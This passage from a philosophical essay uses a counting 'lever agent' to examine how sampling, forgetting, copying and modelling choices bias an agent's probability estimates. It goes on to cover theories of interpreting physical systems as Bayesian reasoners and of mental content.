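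An agent's average for an option can be too low even if the agent never stops sampling it entirely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The expected average of all its draws is −0.141. Ten more payoffs bring a starting average of 1 down to an expected 0.17, while one more payoff brings a starting average of −1 up only to an expected −0.67. Denrell proves that the expected final average is below the true mean for any payoff distribution, as long as a better start always leads to a larger second sample.

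The lever agent's 0.2 for the right lever began as bad luck, but the hot stove effect helps to preserve it. Suppose the left lever keeps the better record for the next 100 turns, and both levers give a reward half the time. The agent will press left about 90 times and right about 10 times. Its record for the left lever will fall from 0.6 to 57/110, or 0.52, while its record for the right lever will rise only from 0.2 to 6/15, or 0.40. The agent will have nearly corrected its overestimate of the left lever, but a third of its underestimate of the right lever will remain.

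Denrell and March point out that slower, less precise or less reliable learning weakens the effect, because the agent repeats its successes less consistently. But the agent then also stays longer with options that really are poor. The lever agent has a similar problem when it makes a tenth of its presses on the lever with the worse record, since that lever may really be worse.

An agent that knows about the hot stove effect might think that it should raise its low estimates. It shouldn't if its prior is right. Imagine many levers whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and agents that use Laplace's rule and follow the same policy of trying again only after food:

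| Results | Share of agents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Food, nothing | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Food, food | 1/3 | 3/4 |

The estimates average 1/2, the same as the levers' chances. Each estimate is also right on average for the agents that have it. For example, the levers that paid nothing on the first press have an average chance of 1/3. Denrell proves that estimates like these are correct on average for any prior, provided the levers are distributed as the prior assumes. But half of the agents have estimates below 1/2, and only a third above it. He also shows that most such learners end up with estimates below the average when payoffs and priors are normally distributed.

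For an agent with a uniform prior, 2/7 is the right estimate from one success in five presses, whatever made it stop pressing. But a modeller who knows that a lever's chance is 0.5 will find that agents following this policy underestimate it by 0.02 on average. The results differ because she averages over agents with the same lever, while each agent averages over the chances its lever might have.

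The hot stove effect and small samples can push people in opposite directions. Suppose one button pays 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, and another always pays 3. In a small sample the 0 may not appear, which favours the risky button. If it does appear, it can put people off trying that button again, which favours the safe one. When Barron and Erev had 48 people choose 400 times, seeing only the payoff of the button they had pressed, the risky button got 63% of choices. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated the experiment with 42 students in Kyoto and got 48%. When the risky button instead paid 32 with probability 0.1, so that both effects favoured the safe one, its share was 28% in the first experiment and 22% in the second.

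Fujikawa concludes that the hot stove effect is about as important as the tendency to neglect rare outcomes. A difference between two groups of people is weak evidence for that. A better test would have shown some of the students what the other button would have paid each time. This removes the hot stove effect, because avoiding a button no longer hides its payoffs.

### States the agent can't tell apart

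An agent can disagree with the modeller even when its record is very long and unbiased. Suppose another box contains a lamp that the agent can't see. The left lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.1 when it is off, and the lamp is on for a random half of the presses. The agent's relative frequency of reward approaches 0.5, while a modeller who sees the lamp gives each press a probability of 0.9 or 0.1.

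The agent's figure is right for presses in general, and Nakajima would call it an internal probability. But the agent lacks information that the modeller has. If the agent will buy or sell a bet on food at half the prize, the modeller can buy when the lamp is on and sell when it is off, gaining 0.4 of the prize per bet on average.

The modeller's own figures may merge states too. If the lever is deterministic, Laplace's demon would give 1 or 0 where she gives 0.9.

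Merged states can cause a mistake when the agent's habits affect which states it meets. Suppose the right lever is better whether the lamp is on or off. The lamp tends to be on in the mornings, when the agent usually presses left, so 80% of its left presses happen with the lamp on and 80% of its right presses happen with the lamp off.

| | Chance with lamp on | Chance with lamp off | Agent's record |
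|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40 |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The 0.60 and 0.40 are accurate records of how often food has followed each kind of press, but the agent goes wrong if it uses them to decide which lever is more likely to bring food now. It could avoid this mistake without seeing the lamp by choosing its lever at random for a while. With the lamp on half the time, its new records would approach 0.45 for left and 0.55 for right.

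### Forgetting, and levers that change

An agent that forgets can have the problems of a small sample no matter how long it lives. If it remembers only its last seven presses of a lever that gives food with probability 0.1, there is a 48% chance that it remembers no food, even after thousands of presses. Hertwig and colleagues mention a 1991 study by Real, who found that foraging bumblebees "underperceive rare events" and gave limited memory as one reason.

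People's choices also seem to depend more on recent draws. In the Haifa experiment, the average payoffs in the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. In their meta-analysis, Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only where people decided for themselves when to stop drawing. It was absent where the experimenter fixed the number of draws, which is evidence against forgetting as the explanation, because those samples were longer on average and gave people more to forget.

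Wulff and colleagues suggest that people may stop drawing when the latest draws settle their choice. The last draws would then agree with the choice even if the person remembered every draw equally well. A modeller who took this agreement as proof of forgetting would be wrong about the person's memory.

An agent with a perfect memory can also be wrong, because old counts mislead it when the world changes. Suppose the modeller secretly raises the left lever's chance of giving food to 0.9 after the agent's first 20 presses, and the next 20 bring food 18 times. The agent's tally is now 30 out of 40, or 0.75. That is the correct frequency for all 40 presses, but it is too low as a forecast of the next one. Counts that faded over time would have come closer to 0.9.

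People who give extra weight to recent draws may be guarding against changes like this. In most of these experiments the probabilities never change, so the habit only makes their estimates worse. The experimenter knows the probabilities are fixed, but the participants may not.

### When a percept makes copies

Suppose a machine shows an agent a red or a green light, each with a chance of 0.5. If the light is green, there is still one agent afterwards. If it is red, the machine copies the agent so that there are ten, all of which remember red. After 1,000 separate agents have used the machine, about 5,000 agents will remember red and about 500 will remember green, so about 10 in 11, or 91%, will remember red.

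More experience won't bring the agents' figure closer to 0.5. If every agent goes through the machine 100 times, the expected number of agents that have seen red k times is proportional to

C(100, k) × 10^k,

where C(100, k) is the number of orders in which k reds can occur. This gives the same shares as 100 independent lights that are each red with probability 10/11. A typical agent will have counted about 91 reds, and nothing in its tally shows that copying took place. A modeller who watches the machine will count red on half of its runs.

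Both have counted correctly, so which figure should an agent use for the next light? Suppose it can buy a bet that pays 1 unit if the light is red. If each copy pays the price x and collects its own prize, the expected total gain is

0.5 × 10(1 − x) − 0.5x,

which is 0 when x = 10/11. If all the copies share one account, which pays and collects only once, the fair price is 0.5.

An agent that knows about the copying and wants to predict the machine should therefore use 0.5. If it wants the resulting agents to do well in total, it can use 0.5 and count the outcome for red ten times, or use 10/11 and count it once. Using 10/11 and also counting red ten times would be a mistake, because it would weight red over green by 100 to 1. An agent that doesn't know about the copying will probably conclude, wrongly, that the chance of red is 10/11. Even so, most of the agents that exist after the next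 light will remember seeing the prediction come true.

It is harder to say what probability an agent should give to the light being red if it wakes up after any copying but before it learns the colour. Some philosophers would say 0.5, because the chance was 0.5 and the agent has learned nothing about the light. Others would say 10/11, because that is the share of agents in its position that come from a red light. The fair prices for the two bets don't settle this, since each side can explain both prices.

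The share of agents with a given memory can also change long after the event. Suppose that an agent that has just seen red always sees blue next. An agent that has just seen blue splits in two, and one of the new agents sees red and the other blue. Starting from one agent that has seen red, the population develops like this:

| Percepts so far | Number of agents | Share whose third percept was blue |
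|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3/5 |
| 6 | 8 | 5/8 |

The share eventually settles near 0.618. It changes because some agents have left more successors than others, even though nobody's third percept has changed. An ordinary probability for the third percept can't be both 1/2 and 2/3, so no single forecast can match the memories of a randomly chosen agent at every stage.

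The share can even depend on what the agents do later. Suppose each agent sees a light that is equally likely to be red or green, and then presses a lever. Pressing left doubles the agents that saw red, and pressing right doubles those that saw green. If they all press left, two-thirds of the resulting agents will remember red, and if they all press right, one-third will. An agent from a population that has always pressed left would have learned a figure of 2/3 from its own counts, but it would be wrong to expect that figure to hold if they all started pressing right.

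One could respond that no way of counting copies is more correct than the others, and that an agent should look for a policy that does well under all of them. The agent wouldn't have to choose the "true" figure, but it would need to know how the copying works, which it can't learn from its tally.

### When the modeller is wrong

Modellers often pool many agents to get enough data, and the result may describe none of them. In Fujikawa's experiment, the risky button, which usually paid 4, got 48% of choices, so the group as a whole looked indifferent, but only three of the 42 students chose it between 45% and 55% of the time. Nine chose it on fewer than a tenth of their turns, and five on more than nine-tenths. Fujikawa suggests that neglect of rare outcomes and the hot stove effect cancelled each other out. That may explain the group's average, but it describes most of the students poorly.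 Two of them never tried the risky button, so the hot stove effect, which requires a bad experience with it, can't be why they avoided it.

Pooling data across animals can also make abrupt learning look gradual. Suppose 100 animals each switch abruptly from choosing at random between two options to always choosing correctly, and ten of them switch each day for ten days. After five days the group is correct 75% of the time, and its learning curve rises smoothly. But no animal ever had a success rate of 75%, so a modeller who fitted a slowly growing count to the curve would be describing a process that none of the animals went through.

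A modeller can make a similar mistake by choosing the wrong categories. Suppose one lever is red and the other blue, and she swaps their positions at random between turns. The agent keeps its tally by colour and presses the red lever nine times in ten. If she records only left and right, she will find that it presses left half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). That figure is correct, but she may wrongly conclude from it that the agent has learned nothing. Recording more presses in the same way wouldn't correct her mistake.

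Researchers have faced this problem when measuring the gap between description and experience. Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 0.2 or less, a limit they admit is somewhat arbitrary. One common measure of the gap uses only the rarest event in each problem. In a choice between 4 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.25, it leaves out the prize of 3, which is nearly as rare. By that measure, the gap almost disappears when both options are risky. Wulff and colleagues used another measure, which includes both prizes, and found that the gap shrinks but remains.

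Even with the right categories, a modeller can attribute a pattern to the wrong cause. Denrell and March note that people usually attribute avoidance of risky or new options to traits such as risk aversion or unwillingness to change. The hot stove effect produces the same avoidance in an agent that has no such trait and only repeats what has worked. To tell these causes apart, the modeller could show the agent the results it would have got from the options it avoids. An agent that avoided them only because of unlucky results should then choose them more often, while an agent that dislikes risk may go on avoiding them.

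## When a store of counts can be interpreted as beliefs

Suppose the modeller opens up an agent and finds out exactly how it works. She can see its counters and knows how each percept changes them, so she no longer has to infer its categories or rule from its behaviour. She may still not know which beliefs, if any, the counters express.

In their simulation, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley chose a mapping from the agent's internal states to probability distributions. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) work out which such mappings are compatible with how a system changes.

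### The consistency condition

A machine, in their sense, has a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the next state (or the probabilities of the next states) for each state and input. It doesn't have to act on its surroundings. To interpret it, the modeller has to add two things:

- a model, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis about the world
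- an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state a probability for each hypothesis.

Let φ(s | h) be the model's probability of input s under hypothesis h, and ψ(h | y) the probability that the map gives to h when the machine is in state y. The machine's predictive probability for s is then an average over the hypotheses:

P(s | y) = Σ ψ(h | y) φ(s | h).

If input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, the interpretation is consistent only if, for every h,

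ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = P(s | y) × ψ(h | y′).

This is Bayes' rule, with the belief assigned to the machine's new state as the posterior. The modeller therefore can't assign beliefs to states freely. Once she has chosen a model and a belief for one state, Bayes' rule determines the belief after each input, and the machine has to move to a state assigned that belief. Virgo and colleagues call a machine with a consistent interpretation a reasoner. In a more general version, the hypotheses are about something that changes, such as whether the hopper is currently full, and the model also describes how it changes.

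The card with 12, 8, 1 and 4 written on it does badly on this test. As a machine, it has only one state, whatever happens in the box. A press that brings food should raise the probability that the lever usually brings food, but the card's state doesn't change, so its belief can't either. The only consistent interpretations are those in which food is uninformative.

### Two counting machines

Virgo and colleagues describe two machines that count. Both receive a series of inputs, each of which is a plus or a minus.

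The state of the two-count machine is a pair of numbers (i, j). Each plus adds 1 to i and each minus adds 1 to j. The state of the difference machine is a single number k, which goes up by 1 with each plus and down by 1 with each minus. If the machines start at (1, 1) and 0, and both receive five pluses and three minuses, the two-count machine ends at (6, 4) and the difference machine ends at 2.

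The modeller can interpret the two-count machine as estimating a coin's unknown chance of landing plus. She assigns the Beta distribution with pseudo-counts i and j to the state (i, j). Bayes' rule adds 1 to the first pseudo-count after a plus and to the second after a minus. The machine updates its counters in the same way, so the interpretation is consistent. The starting state corresponds to a uniform prior, and at (6, 4) the probability that the next toss lands plus is 6/10.

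For the difference machine, she can use just two hypotheses: the coin lands plus with probability 0.75, or with probability 0.25. She assigns to the state k odds of 3^k to 1 in favour of 0.75. A plus is three times as likely under 0.75 as under 0.25, so it should triple the odds, and a minus should divide them by three. Adding 1 to k or subtracting 1 from it does just that. The machine's credence that the bias is 0.75 is therefore

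ψ(0.75 | k) = 3^k / (3^k + 1) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−k)).

At k = 2 the odds are 9 to 1 and the credence is 0.9. The probability of another plus is

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

(The paper's printed formulas appear to contain slips. One swaps the chances of plus and minus, and another gives the two hypotheses probabilities that add up to 1/2. The versions here follow directly from Bayes' rule.)

The two-count machine's state also determines the difference between its counts, so the modeller can give the state (i, j) the belief that the difference machine has at k = i − j. A plus still triples the odds and a minus still divides them by three, so this interpretation of the two-count machine is also consistent. In the state (6, 4), where the difference is 2, the probability of a plus next is 0.6 under one interpretation and 0.70 under the other. After 50 pluses and 48 minuses, the probabilities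 would be 0.51 and 0.70.

The difference machine, however, can't be given the other interpretation. A plus followed by a minus returns it to its earlier state, so the pair must leave all its beliefs unchanged. If the bias is h, the pair has probability h(1 − h), and this must be the same for every hypothesis to which the machine gives nonzero probability. It is 0.1875 for both 0.75 and 0.25. But if the hypotheses were 0.75 and 0.5, the pair would be evidence for 0.5, under which its probability is 0.25. The machine's beliefs should then change, but its state would be the same as before. The same problem would arise if the machine were estimating a bias that could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

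### How many interpretations a machine allows

The two-count machine has many more than two consistent interpretations. The modeller can take any prior over the coin's bias and assign to each state the posterior after the corresponding numbers of pluses and minuses. Another plus then always leads to the state that has the right posterior. Here are some of the possibilities for the record of five pluses and three minuses:

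| Prior over the coin's chance of plus | Probability of another plus | Also works for the difference machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.60 | No |
| Pseudo-counts of 19 for plus and 1 for minus | 0.86 | No |
| 0.75 or 0.25, equally likely | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.89 | Yes |
| 0.6 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.54 | Yes |
| 0.75 or 0.25, with odds of 9 to 1 for 0.25 | 0.50 | Yes |

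So the pseudo-counts are part of the interpretation, at least for a machine that only receives inputs. The two-count machine's counters start at 1 and 1, but a modeller can interpret that starting state as pseudo-counts of 19 and 1 just as well as 1 and 1.

Machines that retain more about their past allow more interpretations. A machine that stored its complete history would allow every Bayesian interpretation of its inputs, because the history determines the posterior for any prior and any model. So the more an agent remembers, the less we can learn about which beliefs it has from how its memory changes.

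The hypotheses don't have to be about coins, either. The same numbers would satisfy the condition if "0.75" meant that a hopper was full and "0.25" that it was nearly empty. Virgo and colleagues accept that adopting an interpretation involves a choice, but leave open whether a designer's intentions or natural selection could settle that choice.

A consistent interpretation can also attribute false beliefs to a machine, because the condition concerns only how the machine responds to inputs, not what produces them. Suppose the difference machine receives the results of a fair coin, and we interpret it as deciding between biases of 0.75 and 0.25. After 100 tosses, the numbers of pluses and minuses will differ by about eight on average. A difference of eight gives odds of 6,561 to 1 for one of the two biases, both of which are wrong, even though every update followed Bayes' rule.

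The machine can also be wrong about the structure of its world. If pluses and minuses strictly alternate, the two-count machine still works as an estimator of a coin's bias, but under that interpretation it treats its inputs as independent tosses and can't detect the pattern.

I think allowing such mistakes is a strength of the theory. The lever agent's 0.6 is too high, so under a theory that only allowed accurate beliefs, it would not count as a belief. An agent should also be able to keep its old beliefs when it moves to a new environment.

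The condition is less satisfactory when the machine receives an input that had probability 0. Bayes' rule doesn't determine a posterior in that case, so the condition allows the machine to go into any state. One of Virgo and colleagues' examples has three states, interpreted as unsure, certain of A and certain of B. Input A moves the machine from unsure to certain of A. If B arrives next, the machine moves at random, and the interpretation still counts as consistent. An agent that uses plain division is in a similar position after its first success, when it gives failure a probability of 0. Virgo and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as requiring beliefs to make sense even after an "impossible" input, but don't develop them.

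The other difficulty is noise. For machines with finitely many states, the condition depends on which changes of state are possible, not on how probable they are. Suppose a faulty counter occasionally jumps to a random value, so that any state could follow any other after any input. The correct posterior would then have to match the belief assigned to every state that could come next. This is possible only if all states are assigned the same belief, so the machine never learns anything. This is true even if the counter jumps only once in a billion inputs. Neurons are noisy, so applying the theory to animals would require a version that tolerates approximate updating. Virgo and colleagues expect that such versions exist but don't provide one.

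### The counter without the beliefs

Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, study the counts of a Dirichlet distribution as a physical process. When an input arrives, the process adds 1 to the count for that category. One can work out the next state from the current counts and the input alone, without using the probability distribution that the counts stand for. They say that the modelling "really is *just* an interpretation".

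Any physical representation can be described without mentioning what it represents. The beads of an abacus move in the same way whether or not anyone takes them to stand for numbers, and we still use an abacus to add. Likewise, a counter may have beliefs even though we can describe how it changes without mentioning them. We would need more than that description to attribute beliefs to it.

Biehl and Kanai wanted to know whether a measure that ignores the interpretation could nevertheless detect that the counter is modelling its inputs. They used one called non-trivial informational closure. It starts with how much the current state reveals about all the past inputs, then subtracts how much new information the latest input brings into the system. For a counter, this works out as

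(entropy of the counts) − (entropy of one input).

For tosses of a fair coin, the measure is 0 bits after one toss, 1.54 after eight and 3.37 after 100, and it grows without limit. A measure of modelling should keep growing here, because a machine that counts the tosses has more and more information about the coin.

Unlike the beliefs, though, the measure doesn't depend on the pseudo-counts the process started with. Suppose that the last of the eight inputs in our record was a plus. A single-step version of the measure equals the logarithm of the relative frequency of the latest input, including that input itself. Here it is log₂(5/8), or −0.68 bits, for any pseudo-counts. The information gain, which measures how far the last plus changed the distribution over the coin's bias, is about 0.061 bits with pseudo-counts of 1 and 1, and about 0.005 bits with pseudo-counts of 19 and 1. Biehl and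 Kanai conclude that the single-step measure can't in general serve as an indicator of information gain, because information gain depends on the prior, which has no effect on the measure.

### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only receives inputs makes no choices that a modeller could use to interpret it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the theory to systems that act. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent gets incomplete information about a hidden state, its actions affect how that state changes, and rewards define its goal. A system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if its beliefs are consistent and every action it takes is the best one according to those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo propose that an agent is a system together with a POMDP that it solves in this sense.

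*Agents and Devices* compares how well different descriptions predict what a system does. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that we already know how the system works, and check whether it can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals. The hidden state and rewards in such an interpretation don't have to exist in the physical world. The actions also don't have to be the best ones in the agent's actual environment, so an agent with a mistaken model can still be interpreted this way.

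Actions can rule out some interpretations. Suppose the two-count machine guesses each input before it arrives, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. When its counts are (6, 4), it should guess plus whether its credence in a plus is 0.6 or 0.70, so the modeller can't distinguish the two credences from its guess. Suppose she then offers it a bet that costs 0.65 and pays 1 if the next input is a plus. The machine should refuse if its credence is 0.6 and accept if it is 0.70. If it accepts, she can reject the interpretation with a uniform prior, provided that the machine values the price and the prize at face value.

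If the prize is worth 1.2 to the machine, however, a credence of 0.6 makes the bet worth 0.72, and the machine should accept. So looking inside the machine hasn't removed the trade-off between credences and values that made its choices hard to interpret from outside. The modeller would also have to rule out some goals, because every action is optimal for an agent that values all outcomes equally.

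The optimality requirement is demanding in another way. The lever agent presses the lever with the worse record one time in ten. If its goal is to get food on the current press, those presses aren't optimal, so the agent doesn't solve the problem. An agent that plans ahead might benefit from trying the other lever, but it would be a coincidence if the best plan were to do so at random on exactly a tenth of its turns. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision rather than realism, and that other notions of agency are possible.

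### Agents that keep something under control

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. If that were right, one could infer from an agent's success that it had a model, without examining its memory. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original theorem applied only to regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove a different theorem that applies to every good regulator, but it is about how an observer can interpret the regulator. In this theorem, a belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities.

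For example, suppose an agent can press a left or a right lever, and the left lever's hopper holds three portions of food. Each left press delivers one portion, and a right press refills the hopper. The agent counts its left presses since the last refill. When the count reaches 3, it presses right and restarts the count at 0. As long as the hopper is full when the agent begins, it will never press left when the hopper is empty.

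The observer first decides which combinations of agent and environment are acceptable. Here, a combination is acceptable unless the agent is about to press left on an empty hopper. She then looks for a set of acceptable combinations that the agent and hopper will never leave once they are in it. If there is such a set, the agent is a good regulator, and she can interpret each of the agent's states as the belief that the environment is in one of the conditions paired with that state in the set.

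The observer can choose among several sets for this agent. The smallest contains only the four combinations that occur if the agent starts at 0 with a full hopper. The largest contains every combination from which things will continue to go well.

| Agent's count | Portions left, using the smallest set | Portions left, using the largest set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
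| 3 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |

Both interpretations are consistent. An agent that believes there are three portions and takes one should conclude that two are left. The theorem allows it to forget some of what it could know, so it may instead conclude that there are two or three, but it can't exclude a possibility that its previous belief left open. The agent behaves the same way under both interpretations, even though at a count of 2, one implies that it is certain one portion is left and the other implies that it is unsure whether there are one, two or three.

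By the theorem, an observer can always find such an interpretation for a good regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues' example is a doorstop, which keeps a door open but has no internal states to switch between. If the hopper refilled itself, an agent that kept no count and always pressed left would be a similar case. An observer could interpret it as believing that the hopper isn't empty, but nothing would change that belief. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change as they find clues and eliminate suspects. So success alone isn't good evidence that an agent has beliefs worth talking about. The observer has to find out how much the agent's success depends on changes in its internal state.

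According to the internal model principle, a related idea from control engineering, a controller that successfully counteracts disturbances must, under certain assumptions, contain a model of whatever causes them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, show that such a model always provides a consistent interpretation, in which each state of the controller stands for the set of outside conditions that correspond to it.

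The beliefs this produces are very simple. They change over time, but observations don't affect them, and the sets corresponding to different states never overlap. The agent with the hopper has beliefs like this under the first interpretation in the table. Once its count matches the hopper, it can continue without checking whether food arrives, and each count corresponds to a different number of portions.

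Baltieri and colleagues stress that the usual assumptions are strong. One is that the controller stops reacting to what it controls once everything is on target. A controller that has to deal with noise often can't stop reacting. The lever agent doesn't stop either, because its tally changes with every result, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. Both of the 2025 theorems deal only with possibilities, so neither could distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.7.

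### The dispute over the free energy principle

According to Friston and his colleagues' free energy principle, self-organising systems must minimise free energy to deal successfully with their surroundings. In the versions that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor examine, the theory nearly provides its own interpretation map. It assumes that the agent and its environment together have settled into stable long-run frequencies. Roughly, it then pairs the internal and external states that go together on average, given the same sensory input, and treats the internal state as a belief centred on the external one.

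This would reduce the modeller's freedom, because the facts about the environment would determine the interpretation. But it wouldn't suit counting agents very well. An ordinary count only goes up, so it never settles into stable long-run frequencies, although counts that fade can. And if a lever always has a chance of 0.5, the chance that goes with any state of the agent is also 0.5 on average. A map of this kind would therefore give the agent a belief of 0.5 whatever its faded counts were, and never the mistaken 0.6. Virgo and colleagues see an advantage in their own approach because it keeps the agent's model separate from its true environment, though they also suggest that the model closest to the truth might have a claim to be the best one.

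In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that the literature on the free energy principle often confuses a model with the thing it represents. Their main example is the Markov blanket, a concept Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables in the network. Once we know their values, the rest of the network adds no information about that variable. For example, if we know the results of all the lever agent's presses, the lever's chance adds no information about the tally. In Pearl's sense, a blanket is a property of the model. Friston and others have also treated blankets as real boundaries between systems and their surroundings, and have used them to draw conclusions about where minds begin and end.

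Bruineberg and colleagues therefore separate two research programmes, which they call inference with a model and inference within a model. A scientist who does inference with a model uses probability theory to describe a system, without claiming that the blankets in her description are boundaries in the world. She may also ask which model an agent uses to infer what is going on around it. Inference within a model is the view that the system physically performs inference and is itself a model of its environment, with a blanket as its actual boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues think this view may have interesting philosophical consequences, but only with metaphysical assumptions that don't follow from the mathematics.

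For the lever agent, inference with a model would include fitting a counting model to its presses, as Baniasadi proposed for the mice, and then looking for evidence that the agent uses such counts. Inference within a model would mean claiming that the physical counter is a model of the levers. The consistency condition helps make that claim precise, but it allows the same counter to be several different models, so it doesn't supply the missing assumptions.

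Facchin's *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that one version of the second programme can't work because it is circular. In this version, blankets are features of our models but are meant to serve as a guide to real boundaries. Finding a variable's blanket, Facchin objects, requires finding its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, so one must already have chosen the variable.

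Suppose the lever agent keeps its tally by scratching marks on the wall of the box. If we start with the variables that describe its body, the marks are outside it, among the things it perceives, but if we include the marks in the starting variables, the tally is inside. We can calculate a blanket in either case, so we can't use the calculation to decide whether the counts are part of the agent. Facchin also denies that blankets can settle the wider debate about whether minds extend beyond the body. If "internal" just means "inside the blanket", and the blanket is drawn to enclose everything that makes up a mind, then every part of the mind is internal by definition.

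Anil Seth and colleagues responded that there is a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real, and another between having a model and being one. In the case of the lever agent, the modeller could then treat its counts as increasingly real as her evidence improved. She might begin with a counting model that predicts the agent's presses, then find a quantity inside the agent that rises by one with each success, and finally show that changing this quantity alters which lever it presses. This seems a sensible way to establish that the agent has counts and uses them. It is less clear that a continuum would help determine what the counts mean, since she could do all of this and still have to choose between two priors that lead to the same presses.

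Defenders of the free energy principle, including Maxwell Ramstead and Friston, answer the charge that they confuse the map with the territory by saying that the principle is a scientist's model of systems that can themselves be described as modelling their surroundings. This reply works if they keep to it. But then, when they describe the lever agent as inferring how often each lever pays, that inference is part of their model of the agent, and they would need a further argument to show that the resulting probability is the agent's own.

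## What fixes the content of the agent's probabilities

The consistency condition limits which beliefs a store of counts can express, but it doesn't determine what the beliefs are about. The lever agent's 12 could stand for 12 portions of food or for 12 of anything else that arrived at the same moments. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks what determines the content of a mental representation, meaning the objects, properties and conditions it is about. Philosophers haven't agreed on an answer, even though scientific psychology relies on mental representations throughout.

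The question of what fixes a probability's content has two parts. The first, about subject matter, is what makes a tally of 12 about food. The second, about degree, is what makes 0.6 the strength of the agent's belief that food will come. On the usual view, credences of 0.7 and 0.8 in rain have the same subject matter and differ only in strength. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold instead that credences are beliefs about evidential probabilities, so the number is part of what the agent believes. The question of degree would then become a second question about subject matter, which would be hard to answer for the lever agent because it has no obvious way of thinking about evidence.

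Three cases help to compare the theories:

- The lever agent, as before, uses its counts to choose a lever.
- The duplicate has the same counts, the same rule and the same sequence of presses and results. But its levers have always delivered wax pellets that look, smell and taste like food. (Its keeper feeds it through a tube.)
- The third agent keeps the same four counts, but nothing in it ever reads them. It presses levers at random.

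The main theories give these answers:

| Theory | Lever agent's tally | Duplicate's tally | Unread tally | Which part it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretivism: content is what the best overall interpretation assigns | About pellets that seem like food | The same | Depends on others of its kind | Both, up to a point |
| Functional role: content is how a state works in the agent | Whatever fits the role | The same | Depends on others of its kind | Mainly degree |
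| Teleosemantics: content depends on what a state is for | About food | About food, if its ancestors ate food | Nothing, unless its ancestors read theirs | Subject matter |
| Externalism: the environment partly fixes content | About food | About wax | Needs another theory | Subject matter |
| Consciousness-based views: original content requires experience | Depends on its experience | The same, at the core | Nothing, unless it could become conscious | Subject matter, and degree only doubtfully |

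### Interpretivism

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what he would have done in other circumstances. We don't yet know what he believes, wants or means. Lewis proposes six principles for getting from the physical facts to the rest, and two of them apply to an agent that doesn't speak:

- Rationalization: the beliefs and desires we ascribe should give the agent good reasons for what it does. Ideally, each act should have the highest expected value according to them.
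- Charity: we should ascribe beliefs that would be reasonable given the agent's evidence, and desires that would be reasonable in its place.

We can't tell from the lever agent's presses alone whether it wants food or wants to avoid it, but charity favours the first reading, because anyone who had seen the agent's record would expect more food from the left lever, which the agent usually presses. Charity also counts against attributing to the agent an estimate of 0.775, which it could reach only by starting out extremely optimistic.

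Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out what he believes. The all-knowing interpreter only dramatises this question, so Karl's beliefs don't depend on anyone's opinion. Two Karls with all the same physical facts would have the same beliefs even if nobody ever interpreted either of them, just as a lever has a centre of gravity before anyone works out where it is.

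The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes that comparison in *Real Patterns*, where he contrasts centres of gravity, which are useful in science, with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost. Both are well defined, but only centres of gravity help to explain anything. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They would still miss real patterns in human behaviour if they never thought of people as having beliefs. They could likewise predict every press by a lever agent made of brass and another made of neurons without noticing that both go for the lever with the better record. For Dennett, the lever agent and the duplicate fit this pattern, but the third agent's presses don't, so its tally adds nothing to what it believes.

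Donald Davidson's version is about speakers. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. He held elsewhere that a creature without language has no beliefs, which would exclude all three agents. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology* (1986), McGinn objects that Davidson's principle of charity would have the absurd consequence that sceptical doubts about the external world couldn't arise. Lewis's version of charity is less vulnerable to this objection because it requires beliefs to be reasonable but allows them to be false. The lever agent, for example, has reasonable but false beliefs about both levers.

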